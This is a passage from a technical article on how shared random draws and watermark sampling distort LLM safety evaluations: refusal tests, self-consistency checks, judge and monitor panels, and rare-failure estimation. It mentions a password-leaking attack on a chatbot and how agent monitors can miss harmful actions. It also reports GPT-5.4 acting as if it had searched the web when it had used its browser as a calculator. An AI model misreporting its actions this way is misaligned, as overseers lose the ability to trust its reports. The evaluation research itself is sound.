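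The number of keys is therefore crucial, but the paper does not state it or the context length, and it does not report repeating the comparison with other keys. It describes a sampler that uses a fixed key and always gives the same completion for the same prompt. If the study used one key throughout, the responses to its 680 harmless prompts may have shared random numbers at the first token and wherever they contained the same phrases.

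A small correlation could explain even the large change in Phi-3-Mini, if the reported 43.5% is a relative increase. Without a watermark, the model refused about 100 of the 680 harmless prompts, so the increase would be about 44 refusals. If all the responses were independent, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 13, and chance would rarely produce a difference of 44. If the watermarked responses had a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation would be about 27, and a difference of 44 would not be very surprising. If the 43.5% means percentage points, the increase is about 296 refusals, which would be within two standard deviations only if the correlation were about 0.4 or higher. A shared first token could produce a correlation that high, but only if it largely determined whether the model refused.

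The study's other results do not rule out this explanation. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the larger models gave more unsafe responses with Gumbel-max sampling. But models in one family usually have the same vocabulary, so the same key and context can give them all the same random numbers, in which case the four results are not independent tests. The watermark's effects also grew with temperature, which fits both explanations because random numbers affect the output more at higher temperatures.

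The drop in truthfulness scores is harder to attribute to one unlucky key. Gumbel-max sampling lowered the scores of all four models in the main experiment, although two larger models stayed close to their unwatermarked scores. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all four would have fallen with probability 1 in 16. The looping within a response described earlier may have caused the drop, and averaging over keys would not remove that effect. Looping should matter less for refusals, which usually come before any phrase has repeated. One key's shared draw could therefore explain much of the shift in refusals, but only repeating the study under many keys would show how much.

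Verma and colleagues also propose a remedy, which is to generate two to four watermarked responses and select the best using a reward model that scores quality and safety. The responses must differ for this to work, so they changed the Gumbel-max sampler. The new sampler converts the noisy token scores into probabilities and draws from them with fresh randomness, instead of always picking the token with the highest score. This restores variety, but the sampler is no longer distortion-free. A token with probability 90% is picked 81.6% of the time on average. By the same calculation, a compliance token with probability 5% is picked 11.7% of the time, so an evaluator using this sampler would overestimate the failure rate.

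With the remedy, the watermarked model matched or exceeded the unwatermarked model in safety and truthfulness. However, a reward model chose the watermarked model's best response from two to four samples, while the unwatermarked model was sampled only once. Showing that the remedy undoes the watermark's effect would require sampling both models the same number of times and selecting responses with the same reward model.

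## Self-consistency and other checks that read agreement as confidence

Red teams search repeated responses for a single failure. Evaluators also use repeated responses to measure how consistently a model answers. Getting the same answer ten times seems a good reason to trust it only if the responses come from separate draws, because ten copies of one draw match whether or not the model is reliable.

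### How the checks work

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced majority voting over sampled lines of reasoning to improve answers. Voting over 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%.

Voting works because correct lines of reasoning end at the same answer, while different mistakes tend to lead to different answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the vote can succeed even if only 30% of responses are correct. If the wrong responses are spread evenly over seven other answers, each gets about 10% of the votes, and the correct answer wins a vote among 100 independent responses more than 99% of the time. The winner's share of the votes also serves as a measure of confidence.

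Voting requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers. For free text, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how widely the meanings of the answers vary:

1. The program samples ten answers to the question.
2. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one.
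3. It computes the entropy −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

The entropy is zero if all ten answers mean the same, and about 3.3 bits if they all differ. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a very small model was sampled five times on a multiple-choice question and answered D, A, B, D and C, an entropy of 1.92 bits. The correct answer was B. In a single response, the model had chosen D with a token probability close to 1, so the problem showed only in the repeated samples.

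Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to find confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the correct variant of a protein and sometimes a different one. An evaluator who never changes the seed cannot observe this variation.

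A third check, SelfCheckGPT, tests each sentence of a longer text. According to *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025), it generates a main response at temperature 0 and several more at temperature 1. It then compares each sentence of the main response with each of the other responses and gives a high hallucination score to sentences they don't support.

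### Why agreement needs separate draws

Agreement among responses is evidence that an answer is right only if the responses could have disagreed. Suppose a model answers half of the questions in a test correctly with probability 95%, and on the other half chooses evenly among four options. Ten independent responses are unanimous on about 60% of the questions in the first half, but on only about four in a million in the second, so a unanimous answer is almost certainly right. If all ten responses come from the same random draw, they are unanimous on every question, and a unanimous answer is right only 60% of the time.

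When responses share a draw, a majority vote is as accurate as a single response, so the correct answer with 30% support wins 30% of the time instead of almost always. Semantic entropy is zero for every question, including the one on which the small model gave four different answers.

SelfCheckGPT's main response uses no random numbers, so it can still differ from the sampled responses when those are all identical. Each sentence in the main response is then effectively checked against only one other response. SelfCheckGPT can therefore give a false sentence the best possible score because that response happens to repeat it, or a true sentence the worst possible score because that response happens to contradict it.

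### What vLLM's watermark does to voting

Guo and colleagues tested vLLM's Gumbel-max watermark on Qwen2.5-7B and counted identical responses. They also checked whether the majority answer among the ten responses to each question was correct, and whether its vote share predicted correctness. They repeated the test with three keys.

They scored the prediction by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen question the majority got right has a higher vote share than a randomly chosen question it got wrong, with a tie counting as half. A perfect measure of confidence scores 100%, and one that is no better than chance scores 50%.

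The table gives each result without the watermark and then with vLLM's default watermark.

| Task and answer format | Requests with ten identical responses | Accuracy of the majority answer | AUROC of the vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, short answer | 36% → 99.9% | 57.1% → 54.7% | 83% → 50% |
| TriviaQA, reasoning first | 2% → 88% | 63.5% → 59.4% | 87% → 52% |
| TriviaQA, JSON | 0% → 99% | 59.3% → 54.4% | 85% → 50% |
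| GSM8K, plain text | 0% → 8% | 92.8% → 90.7% | 89% → 82% |
| GSM8K, JSON | 0% → 23% | 92.8% → 88.3% | 91% → 76% |

The fall to 50% on short answers follows from the definition of AUROC. When all ten responses to nearly every question are identical, nearly every vote share is 100%, so almost every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie. Ministral-3-8B's AUROC on short answers also fell to 50%, from 87%.

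Accuracy fell much less than AUROC, so an evaluator who tracks only accuracy could overlook the problem. Suppose an application sends a question to a human whenever the vote share is below 70%. With the watermark, it would send almost none of the short-answer questions, although the model gets 45% of them wrong.

The small drop in accuracy still cancels the benefit of voting. In a larger test with five models, going from one response to ten without a watermark raised accuracy on TriviaQA by 5.5 points on average, but a fixed-key watermark lowered the accuracy of the ten-response vote by 6.1 points.

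The fixed key reduced the AUROC of semantic entropy as much as that of the vote share. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 84% and 87% without a watermark, depending on the model and format, and the fixed key lowered it by 18 to 33 points.

### Why long reasoning suffers less

Under vLLM's watermark, responses diverge only after a context repeats, which is more likely in a long worked solution than in a short answer. In the TriviaQA test, where responses included brief reasoning, all ten responses were still identical for 88% of requests.

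Diverging early also makes responses less likely to reach the same final answer just because they share random numbers. The responses may end with the same phrase and so draw the answer with the same random numbers, but by then the reasoning has usually settled the answer. Shared random numbers matter most when the answer is still open at the last step. If the reasoning in one response makes 18 the answer with probability 99% and the reasoning in another makes it 26 with probability 99%, Gumbel-max sampling with shared random numbers still gives different answers about 98% of the time, as independent draws would.

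### Results for SynthID-Text

Guo and colleagues also tested SynthID-Text's tournament sampling on the same five models. On TriviaQA, it lowered the AUROC of the vote share by 4.5 to 14.9 points and that of semantic entropy by 9.2 points on average. That is about a third of the loss under a fixed-key Gumbel-max watermark, because the tournament keeps some true randomness.

On GSM8K, the changes in AUROC ranged from a gain of 3.0 points to a loss of 7.4, and most were within the margin of error. The accuracy of the majority answer fell in every GSM8K test, by 0.8 to 4.4 points. Each test used only three keys, so some of these differences may come from the particular keys.

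The study used its own implementation of SynthID-Text, with four-token contexts and 30 tournament layers. Google and Anthropic may use other settings, and the largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, so the figures don't transfer directly to Gemini or Claude. But given these figures, it isn't safe to assume that a watermarked model's vote share measures confidence as well as it would without the watermark.

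### Five judges and one draw

A judge model's verdict can vary between samples, so evaluators may ask it several times and combine the verdicts. A monitor for an AI agent can use the same kind of vote to decide whether to block an action.

Suppose five judges each have a 10% chance of missing a given harmful output. The table shows how the number of harmful outputs the panel misses depends on how many judges must flag an output for it to count as harmful.

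| Judges needed to flag an output | Missed with independent draws | Missed with one shared draw |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 0.001% | 10% |
| At least three | 0.86% | 10% |
| All five | 41% | 10% |

With independent draws, a majority vote fails only if three or more judges miss the same output, which has a probability of 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086. With a shared draw, the five verdicts are always the same, so the panel's miss rate is 0.1 under any voting rule. An evaluator who measured one judge's miss rate and assumed independence would therefore underestimate the majority vote's miss rate by a factor of almost 12. Shared draws reduce misses only under the strictest rule, which requires all five judges to flag an output.

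The judges' agreement would also be misleading. Judges that share a draw are unanimous on all of the harmful outputs, which looks like perfect reliability, while independent judges would be unanimous on 59% of them.

The format of the verdict affects how strongly the judges agree. A one-word verdict resembles a short TriviaQA answer, so a fixed-key watermark will make repeated verdicts identical. Repeated runs have more chance to diverge if the judge writes a long analysis first.

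A judge's one-word verdicts on different outputs can also share random numbers, as first tokens do across prompts. If they do, a judge with a 10% chance of missing each harmful output will miss all of them under 10% of keys and none under the other 90%. An evaluator who checks the judge on 500 known harmful outputs under one key would probably find no misses, and might then rely on it after the key changes.

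In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) built a filter in which several identical checkers vote on each response. The system generates new responses until enough checkers approve one. Watts and Sokol note that the method requires some randomness so that the checkers do not always agree.

In one test, a customer service chatbot was told to keep a password secret, but one attack made it reveal the password in 11 of 50 responses. With six checkers, 32 of 1,000 approved responses (3.2%) were unsafe. A single checker approved about 18% of the unsafe responses and 95% of the safe ones. If all six had shared one random draw, they would have acted as a single checker, and about 5.2% of the approved responses would have been unsafe. The filter would still have been much better than none, but five of the six checks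 would have added nothing.

Refusal-consistency tests have the same weakness. The evaluator sends a harmful request several times and calls the refusal stable if every response is a refusal. If the model complies 20% of the time, ten independent responses will all be refusals 11% of the time. If the ten responses share a draw, that rises to 80%, so most such requests would pass the test. The other 20% would look like requests that the model always accepts. When refusals are short, a fixed-key watermark could hide much of the variation that Larsen found between responses to the same harmful prompt.

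### When the model repeats its own mistake

Fresh randomness removes agreement caused by the sampler, but samples can also agree because the model assigns nearly all the probability to one answer. This is why some short-answer requests returned ten identical responses even without a watermark, and some of those answers may have been wrong.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such wrong answers in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counting an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the wrong answer from greedy decoding. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy detected errors that varied between samples with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones.

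Common misconceptions are one source of such errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, and found an AUROC of only 0.58. Farquhar had acknowledged this limit when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the method, adding that the most dangerous failures come when a system is confident and systematic.

Reasoning can make a model's wrong answers more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models, each with its reasoning mode on and off and its weights unchanged. On competition mathematics problems, two independently drawn wrong answers from the smaller model matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it. The rate rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. However, reasoning also reduced the share of problems on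 which fewer than half of the responses were correct, from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled, so voting was still useful overall, but the remaining errors were harder to outvote.

The five-judge example assumed that a judge has the same 10% chance of missing every harmful output. Suppose instead that the judges always miss the same 5% of harmful outputs, perhaps because those outputs are in an unusual format, and miss the rest just often enough to bring the total to 10%. Each judge tested alone still misses 10%. But with independent draws, a majority vote now misses 5.1% of harmful outputs instead of 0.86%, and adding more judges cannot bring this below 5%.

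Watts and Sokol observed a milder form of this. They found that 3.2% of approved responses were unsafe, with a 95% interval of 2.3% to 4.5%. They estimated 2.2% when they assumed that all unsafe responses were equally likely to win approval, and 4.2% when they allowed some to win approval more often than others. Only the second estimate falls within the interval.

A different model may catch errors that repeated samples from one model cannot reveal. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Those were factual questions, and models may share more of their mistakes when they act as judges, as the models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* did.

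## Estimating rare failure rates for deployment

Many safety tests produce no failures. Such a result puts an upper limit on the failure probability, but the size of that limit depends on how many responses came from separate draws.

### What a test without failures shows

Suppose an evaluator sends a prompt n times with fresh randomness and sees no failures. If the failure probability is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

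(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 clean responses, the bound is about 1%.

If all 300 responses share one draw, the chance of a clean result is 1 − p, where p is the failure probability. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound on p of 95% at 95% confidence, the same bound a single clean response would give. If the responses come from ten seeds, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

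Under a fixed watermark key, 300 responses with different wording and no failures bound only the failure rate under that key. The model might always fail under some keys and never under others, so without further knowledge, the upper bound on the failure rate averaged over keys is again 95%. We can't use the design effect to tighten this bound, because a run without failures gives no estimate of the correlation between responses.

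Even when each trial uses fresh randomness, common test sets are too small to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers a model that fails on 0.1% of trials. The model would have a 73% chance of passing all 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, the set used by Angell and colleagues, and a 59% chance of passing all 520 in AdvBench. Lowering the chance of a clean pass to 5% takes about 3,000 independent trials. If the failures depended on one random draw shared by the whole test, the model would pass 99.9% of the time, however many requests the test contained.

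When an evaluation finds no harmful responses, it also gives no lower bound above zero on the failure rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) lists this as a major limitation of the standard exact confidence interval. The evaluator cannot tell whether harmful responses are rare or impossible.

### The cost of brute force

The simplest remedy is to draw more responses. This requires only fresh randomness from the sampler, but it takes a lot of compute. A failure with probability 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 responses to find with 95% confidence. Measuring its rate takes many more, because the relative standard error is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, or a million responses.

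*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) makes the same point about memorised text, and finds that reliable estimation takes orders of magnitude more sampling than detection. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ with a 10% error would take about 10¹¹ responses. Researchers have therefore developed methods that make rare failures more common during the test and then correct the estimate to account for this.

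### Importance sampling from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues sample from an altered version of the model that fails more often. They compute the average difference between the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add it to the activations during text generation. To keep the altered version close to the original, they can blend the two models' token probabilities or switch to the original after the first few tokens.

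Each harmful response then counts according to how likely the original model was to write it. Let P(y) be the probability of response y under the original model and U(y) its probability under the unsafe version. With h(y) equal to 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k responses is

p̂ = (1/k) × the sum of h(y) × P(y)/U(y)

Suppose the original model gives a harmful response with probability 0.0001 and the unsafe version does so with probability 0.2. If every harmful response is 2,000 times as likely under the unsafe version, each one has a weight of 1/2,000, or 0.0005. Among 500 responses from the unsafe version, about 100 are harmful, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 9% of the estimate. Sampling the original model 500 times would most likely produce no harmful responses.

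In practice, the weights vary between responses, which reduces the saving. Angell and colleagues checked their importance sampling estimates for the 313 requests against estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples per request. Importance sampling matched the ordinary estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁴.

The unsafe version still needs a new random draw for each response. If the 500 responses in the example shared one draw, the estimate would be 0.0005 (five times too high) with probability 20% and zero otherwise. It would be correct only on average over many seeds.

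In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) extended importance sampling to probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ by training the model to produce the event more often. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates based on 128 responses after training were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true value. Even with training included, the method was over 800 times as efficient as brute-force sampling. The models were small, the responses were at most 50 tokens long, and most of the events were simple, such as the appearance of a particular token.

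Importance sampling can also miss failures. If the altered model learns to produce one kind of harmful response and rarely produces another, the estimate will usually be too low. Yang and colleagues warn that checking the weights in a sample won't detect this, because the sample doesn't include the missing responses. Finding no failures in a sample from an altered model therefore doesn't justify using the rule of three to bound the original model's failure rate.

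### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the highest failure probability among the many queries that users will send after release. They measure the failure probability of each query in a small test and extrapolate from the ten riskiest.

The forecasting method converts each query's failure probability p to a score, −log(−log p). In the upper tail, this score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest 1% of test queries have failure probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, as the number of queries grows tenfold. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase reduces it by another third, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest query in 100,000 would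 then have a failure probability of about 1.7%, even though a test of 1,000 queries might have produced no failures.

Jones and colleagues tested this on queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. The method assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers who adapt their queries would violate this assumption.

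For most of these tests, the researchers chose a specific harmful sentence and calculated the model's probability of writing it, which requires no sampling. But a model can word the same instructions in many ways, so in a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 responses per query and counted those containing a telltale keyword.

That version depends on the sampler. If the generator restarted from the same seed before each response, every query would appear to fail either 0% or 100% of the time. Neither value has a finite score, so the evaluator could not fit a line. Reusing only some seeds is harder to notice and makes the measured rates noisier. Some queries will then by chance look riskier than they are, and the forecast relies on the queries that look riskiest.

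Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches, using importance sampling to measure each query's failure rate and extrapolation to forecast the worst case among held-out queries. Their method takes less computation than brute force and does not rely on one harmful sentence.

### Why token probabilities do not depend on the seed

The probability of a complete response is the product of the model's token probabilities, so it does not depend on the seed or key the deployed system uses. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.01 at the start of a response after the deployed temperature and cut-offs are applied, an evaluator with access to that number knows, without sampling, that on average 1% of responses will start with "Sure".

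Yang and colleagues checked their estimates this way. To find the probability that a given token appears anywhere in a response, they generated ordinary responses and added up the model's probability of choosing that token at each step, stopping once the token appeared. A token can make its first appearance at only one step, so the average of this sum is exactly the probability that it appears. Even responses that never contain the token contribute to the estimate. For the rarest events on each model, the estimated standard error was only about 1%.

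The evaluator's random numbers still affect the estimate after the first step, because they determine the earlier words from which the next word is predicted. If all the responses share a seed, they follow the same text, and the estimate reflects only that text. The evaluator therefore needs fresh random numbers for each response, but not the deployed system's seed or key.

These methods estimate the average failure rate over keys. Measuring the rate under the current key requires either the key or responses from the deployed system.

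Much of this becomes impossible when an API returns only text. Without token probabilities, the evaluator can't calculate P(y) or the importance weights that depend on it, and can measure the chance of a specific harmful sentence only by sampling until it appears. The evaluator must also rely on the API's own random numbers, so they can't separate the model's failure probability from the effect of the current key. The provider has the probabilities, so it can separate the two and could publish estimates based on them.

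### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

Another group of methods treats a rare failure as a series of more likely steps. Suppose 1% of responses start by complying, and 1% of those go on to give dangerous details, so the overall failure probability is 10⁻⁴. An evaluator could start 1,000 responses, keep the ten or so that start by complying, and continue each one 100 times. About ten of these 1,000 continuations would contain dangerous details, giving an estimate of 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴. Finding ten failures by sampling complete responses from scratch would take about 100,000 responses.

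*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea without altering the model. Its method periodically shifts the sampling budget towards partial responses that seem more likely to end in failure.

This approach works only if each copy of a partial response gets its own random numbers. With a single-key Gumbel-max watermark, all 100 continuations of a partial response would stay identical until a context repeats. In the example, the 1,000 continuations might contain only ten distinct texts, and the evaluator would usually find no failure.

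Splitting can also be applied to the input. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies greedy decoding, where the seed has no effect and the only randomness is in the choice of prompt. It estimates how often a random prompt makes a particular token the model's first choice, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The method repeatedly keeps the model activations closest to producing the token and makes small random changes to them. Earlier methods that searched for prompts directly often found none and gave an estimate of zero, which reflects a failed search and is not evidence of safety. The new method requires access to the activations and was tested on models with at most four layers.

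Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only prompts and responses. Their method, RareTrap, turns random numbers into prompts with the help of a small open model, and then searches for prompts that cause extreme behaviour. One test estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to high reasoning effort, would write at least 20,000 tokens:

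1. RareTrap sent 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens.
2. It made small random changes to the prompts behind those responses, and accepted a change only if the new response also had at least 878 tokens. The longest tenth of this second set had at least 1,719 tokens.
3. It repeated this step, which raised the threshold to 8,118 tokens.
4. In the last set, about a third of the responses reached 20,000 tokens.

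The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. It took 3,700 requests. Ordinary sampling would have produced only about one such response in that many requests.

For open models, Eshra and colleagues used greedy decoding, so the estimates depend only on the prompts. For Claude and GPT-5.4, they used the providers' default sampling, so a response could be long because of the prompt, the random numbers or both. If an API reused its random numbers, the estimate would apply only to those numbers.

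The choice of prompts matters at least as much. Using a different small model to construct them changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a way to compare models under controlled conditions, not as failure rates that users would experience.

### One prompt, a million requests

Suppose users send the same prompt a million times, and the failure probability is 10⁻⁴. The way the system draws its random numbers doesn't change the average number of failures, which is 100, but it greatly changes which numbers of failures are likely.

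| Random numbers | Chance of no failures | Number of failures otherwise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh for every response | practically zero | usually 80 to 120 | 100 |
| 1,000 draws, each shared by 1,000 responses | 90.5% | usually 1,000 | 100 |
| One draw shared by all responses | 99.99% | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Traffic resembles the first row when the server gives every response fresh randomness, even if thousands of users send the same prompt. It resembles the last row when an automated service sends a fixed prompt with a fixed seed, or when a cache stores one response and returns it to everyone. A Gumbel-max watermark with one key has a similar effect on short answers, while SynthID-Text falls somewhere between the first and last rows.

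Changing the key turns the last row into a series of separate draws, one for each key. If the system receives a million of these requests a day and changes its key every night, every response to the prompt will fail for a whole day about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years.

With fresh randomness, the operator can expect the first failure after about 10,000 requests, and the failures that follow give a fair estimate of the rate. The operator gets no such warning when all requests share one draw. The average harm is the same in both cases if each failure affects one user separately, but it can be much greater with a shared draw if failures make each other worse, for instance when a thousand copies of an agent delete the same company's backups on the same day.

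Most traffic contains many different prompts, which makes a complete failure less likely. But different prompts can still share random numbers, so if a provider uses one key for all its customers, changing that key could increase failures across many unrelated prompts at once.

### More prompts or more repeats

Some failures depend little on the sampler. A particular word, number or format in the prompt can make the model fail almost every time, and repeatedly sampling prompts without that trigger will not reveal the failure.

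The table compares four tests with 3,000 responses each. In the first case, every prompt fails 0.1% of the time. In the second, one prompt in 1,000 always fails and the rest never do. A user who sends a random prompt has a 0.1% risk in both cases. The shared-draw results apply when the same random numbers cause the failure on every prompt.

| Test | Chance of finding a random failure | Chance of finding a prompt that always fails |
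|---|---|---|
| 3,000 prompts once each, fresh randomness | 95% | 95% |
| 30 prompts 100 times each, fresh randomness | 95% | 3% |
| 3,000 prompts once each, one shared draw | 0.1% | 95% |
| 30 prompts 100 times each, one shared draw | 0.1% | 3% |

When failures depend on the prompt, n in the rule of three is the number of independently chosen prompts, not the number of responses. An evaluator who sees no failures in 30 prompts can conclude only that fewer than about 10% of prompts always fail, even after 100 responses to each. If the total number of responses is fixed and each uses fresh randomness, using a new prompt for every response is at least as likely to find a failure somewhere in the traffic as repeating prompts. A few repeats help identify prompts whose refusals flip easily, as Larsen found. Many repeats are necessary to measure what an attacker could achieve by retrying one prompt.

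Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that failures depend on the input. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of their school mathematics problem templates by changing the names and numbers. In one template, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. In another, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's errors occurred when the number of cups of water was 1, which led the model to make an unnecessary unit conversion. A test without those values would have missed most of the failures.

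Majority voting made the pattern clearer by removing many of the errors that varied between responses, which left the remaining errors concentrated on fewer inputs. Kim and colleagues then sampled more often from the inputs that tended to fail and reweighted the results, which reduced the number of model runs by a factor of up to 156. To save computation, they drew each vote from a stored pool of 16 to 40 responses per input instead of generating new ones. The result for a single input therefore depends partly on which responses were in its pool, although this matters less for a pattern across 100,000 inputs.

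Small changes in wording can also greatly change the probability of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. One rewording of a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response from about one in a million to 19%. Sending the original request 10,000 times would have had only about a 1% chance of producing a harmful response, while sending the reworded version five times would probably have produced one. This was the riskiest of the 25 versions, so a typical rewording has a smaller effect. But users phrase requests in many ways, and the failure probability for one wording can be a poor guide to the others.

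Real conversations are a good source of varied prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes conversations with an earlier model, removes everything after a chosen user message, and has the new model write the next response. Each conversation provides one response, so each additional sample tests a different prompt instead of repeating an earlier one.

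Williams and colleagues also calculated how rare a new kind of misbehaviour could be before an audit of about 700,000 responses might miss it. They assumed auditors would notice anything that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 2.9 in 100,000 would occur 20 times on average and has about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there are up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour at this rate, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

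This calculation assumes that the responses are independent. If a behaviour depended on random numbers that all 700,000 responses shared, the audit would miss it more than 99.99% of the time. If it depended on a feature of the prompt instead, the audit would work about as well as planned, even with shared random numbers.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were usually close to the rates OpenAI later measured, but some were far off. GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses, compared with a forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues suspect that the largest errors came mainly from differences between the sampling pipelines used in the test and in the deployed product. Realistic prompts are therefore not enough for accurate forecasts if the software that generates the responses differs from the deployed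 version.

Past conversations also can't reveal failures that depend on features they don't contain. Williams and colleagues note that new tools may create risks that old prompts don't trigger. Testing for these risks requires new prompts written with the new tools in mind. Williams and colleagues also note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more often, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

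## When fixed or shared randomness improves an evaluation

Sharing random numbers between responses makes an estimate of a model's failure rate less precise, but it can make a comparison between two models more precise. A developer who has just retrained a model often cares more about whether the failure rate rose or fell than about the rate itself. Part of any measured difference comes from random variation in sampling, and giving both models the same random numbers cancels some of that variation.

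### Common random numbers

Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers. According to *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013), which applies it to models of factories and call centres, the aim is to ensure any difference in results comes from the two systems being compared rather than from random fluctuations in the conditions.

If A and B are the two models' scores on the same prompt, the variance of their difference is

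Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance between two models' scores on a given prompt is usually positive when the models share random numbers, and zero when they use separate ones. A positive covariance reduces the variance of the difference between the scores by twice the covariance. *FlowCred* (2026) uses the same identity to compare candidate prompts when training text-to-video systems.

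Suppose a model complies with a harmful prompt 5% of the time before retraining and 3% afterwards, and the first token determines whether it complies. The old model complies if the random number used to sample that token is above 0.95, and the new one if it is above 0.97. The developer draws 1,000 responses from each model.

With separate random numbers, the variance of the difference is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0766 per pair, so the standard error over 1,000 pairs is 0.88 percentage points. With shared numbers, the old model complies whenever the new one does, so both comply in 3% of pairs and the covariance is 0.03 − 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0285. The variance falls to 0.0766 − 2 × 0.0285 = 0.0196, and the standard error to 0.44 points. About 256 pairs with shared numbers would be as precise as 1,000 with separate numbers.

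Each pair needs its own random number. If the developer used one number for all 1,000 pairs, the measured difference would be 100 percentage points with probability 2% and zero otherwise. The same can happen when someone tests two versions of a model under one fixed watermark key.

The developer also has to compute the standard error from the 1,000 differences, because the usual formula for two independent samples would still give 0.88 points. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* repeats a textbook warning that the only way to learn the gain is to run the simulation again without shared numbers. However, an evaluator who keeps every score can estimate the gain from the paired run, by comparing the variance of the differences with the sum of the two models' variances, which is the variance that separate random numbers would have given on that prompt. This check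 is worthwhile because shared numbers make the comparison less precise if the two models' scores have a negative covariance.

### How many responses it saves

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, apply common random numbers to language models. They prove that sharing random numbers reduces the variance when both models choose between the same two one-token answers, provided that raising a token's probability never makes the sampler stop choosing it. For more than two answers, they prove the same result for Gumbel-max sampling if the models are similar enough.

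Later experiments tested Llama models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. With shared random numbers, comparing the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions on college computer science took 40% fewer samples for the same estimation error. The saving reached 75% for pairs of more similar models. For very different models, the scores were almost uncorrelated and there was no saving. The method also requires models with the same vocabulary, because each random number is assigned to a particular token.

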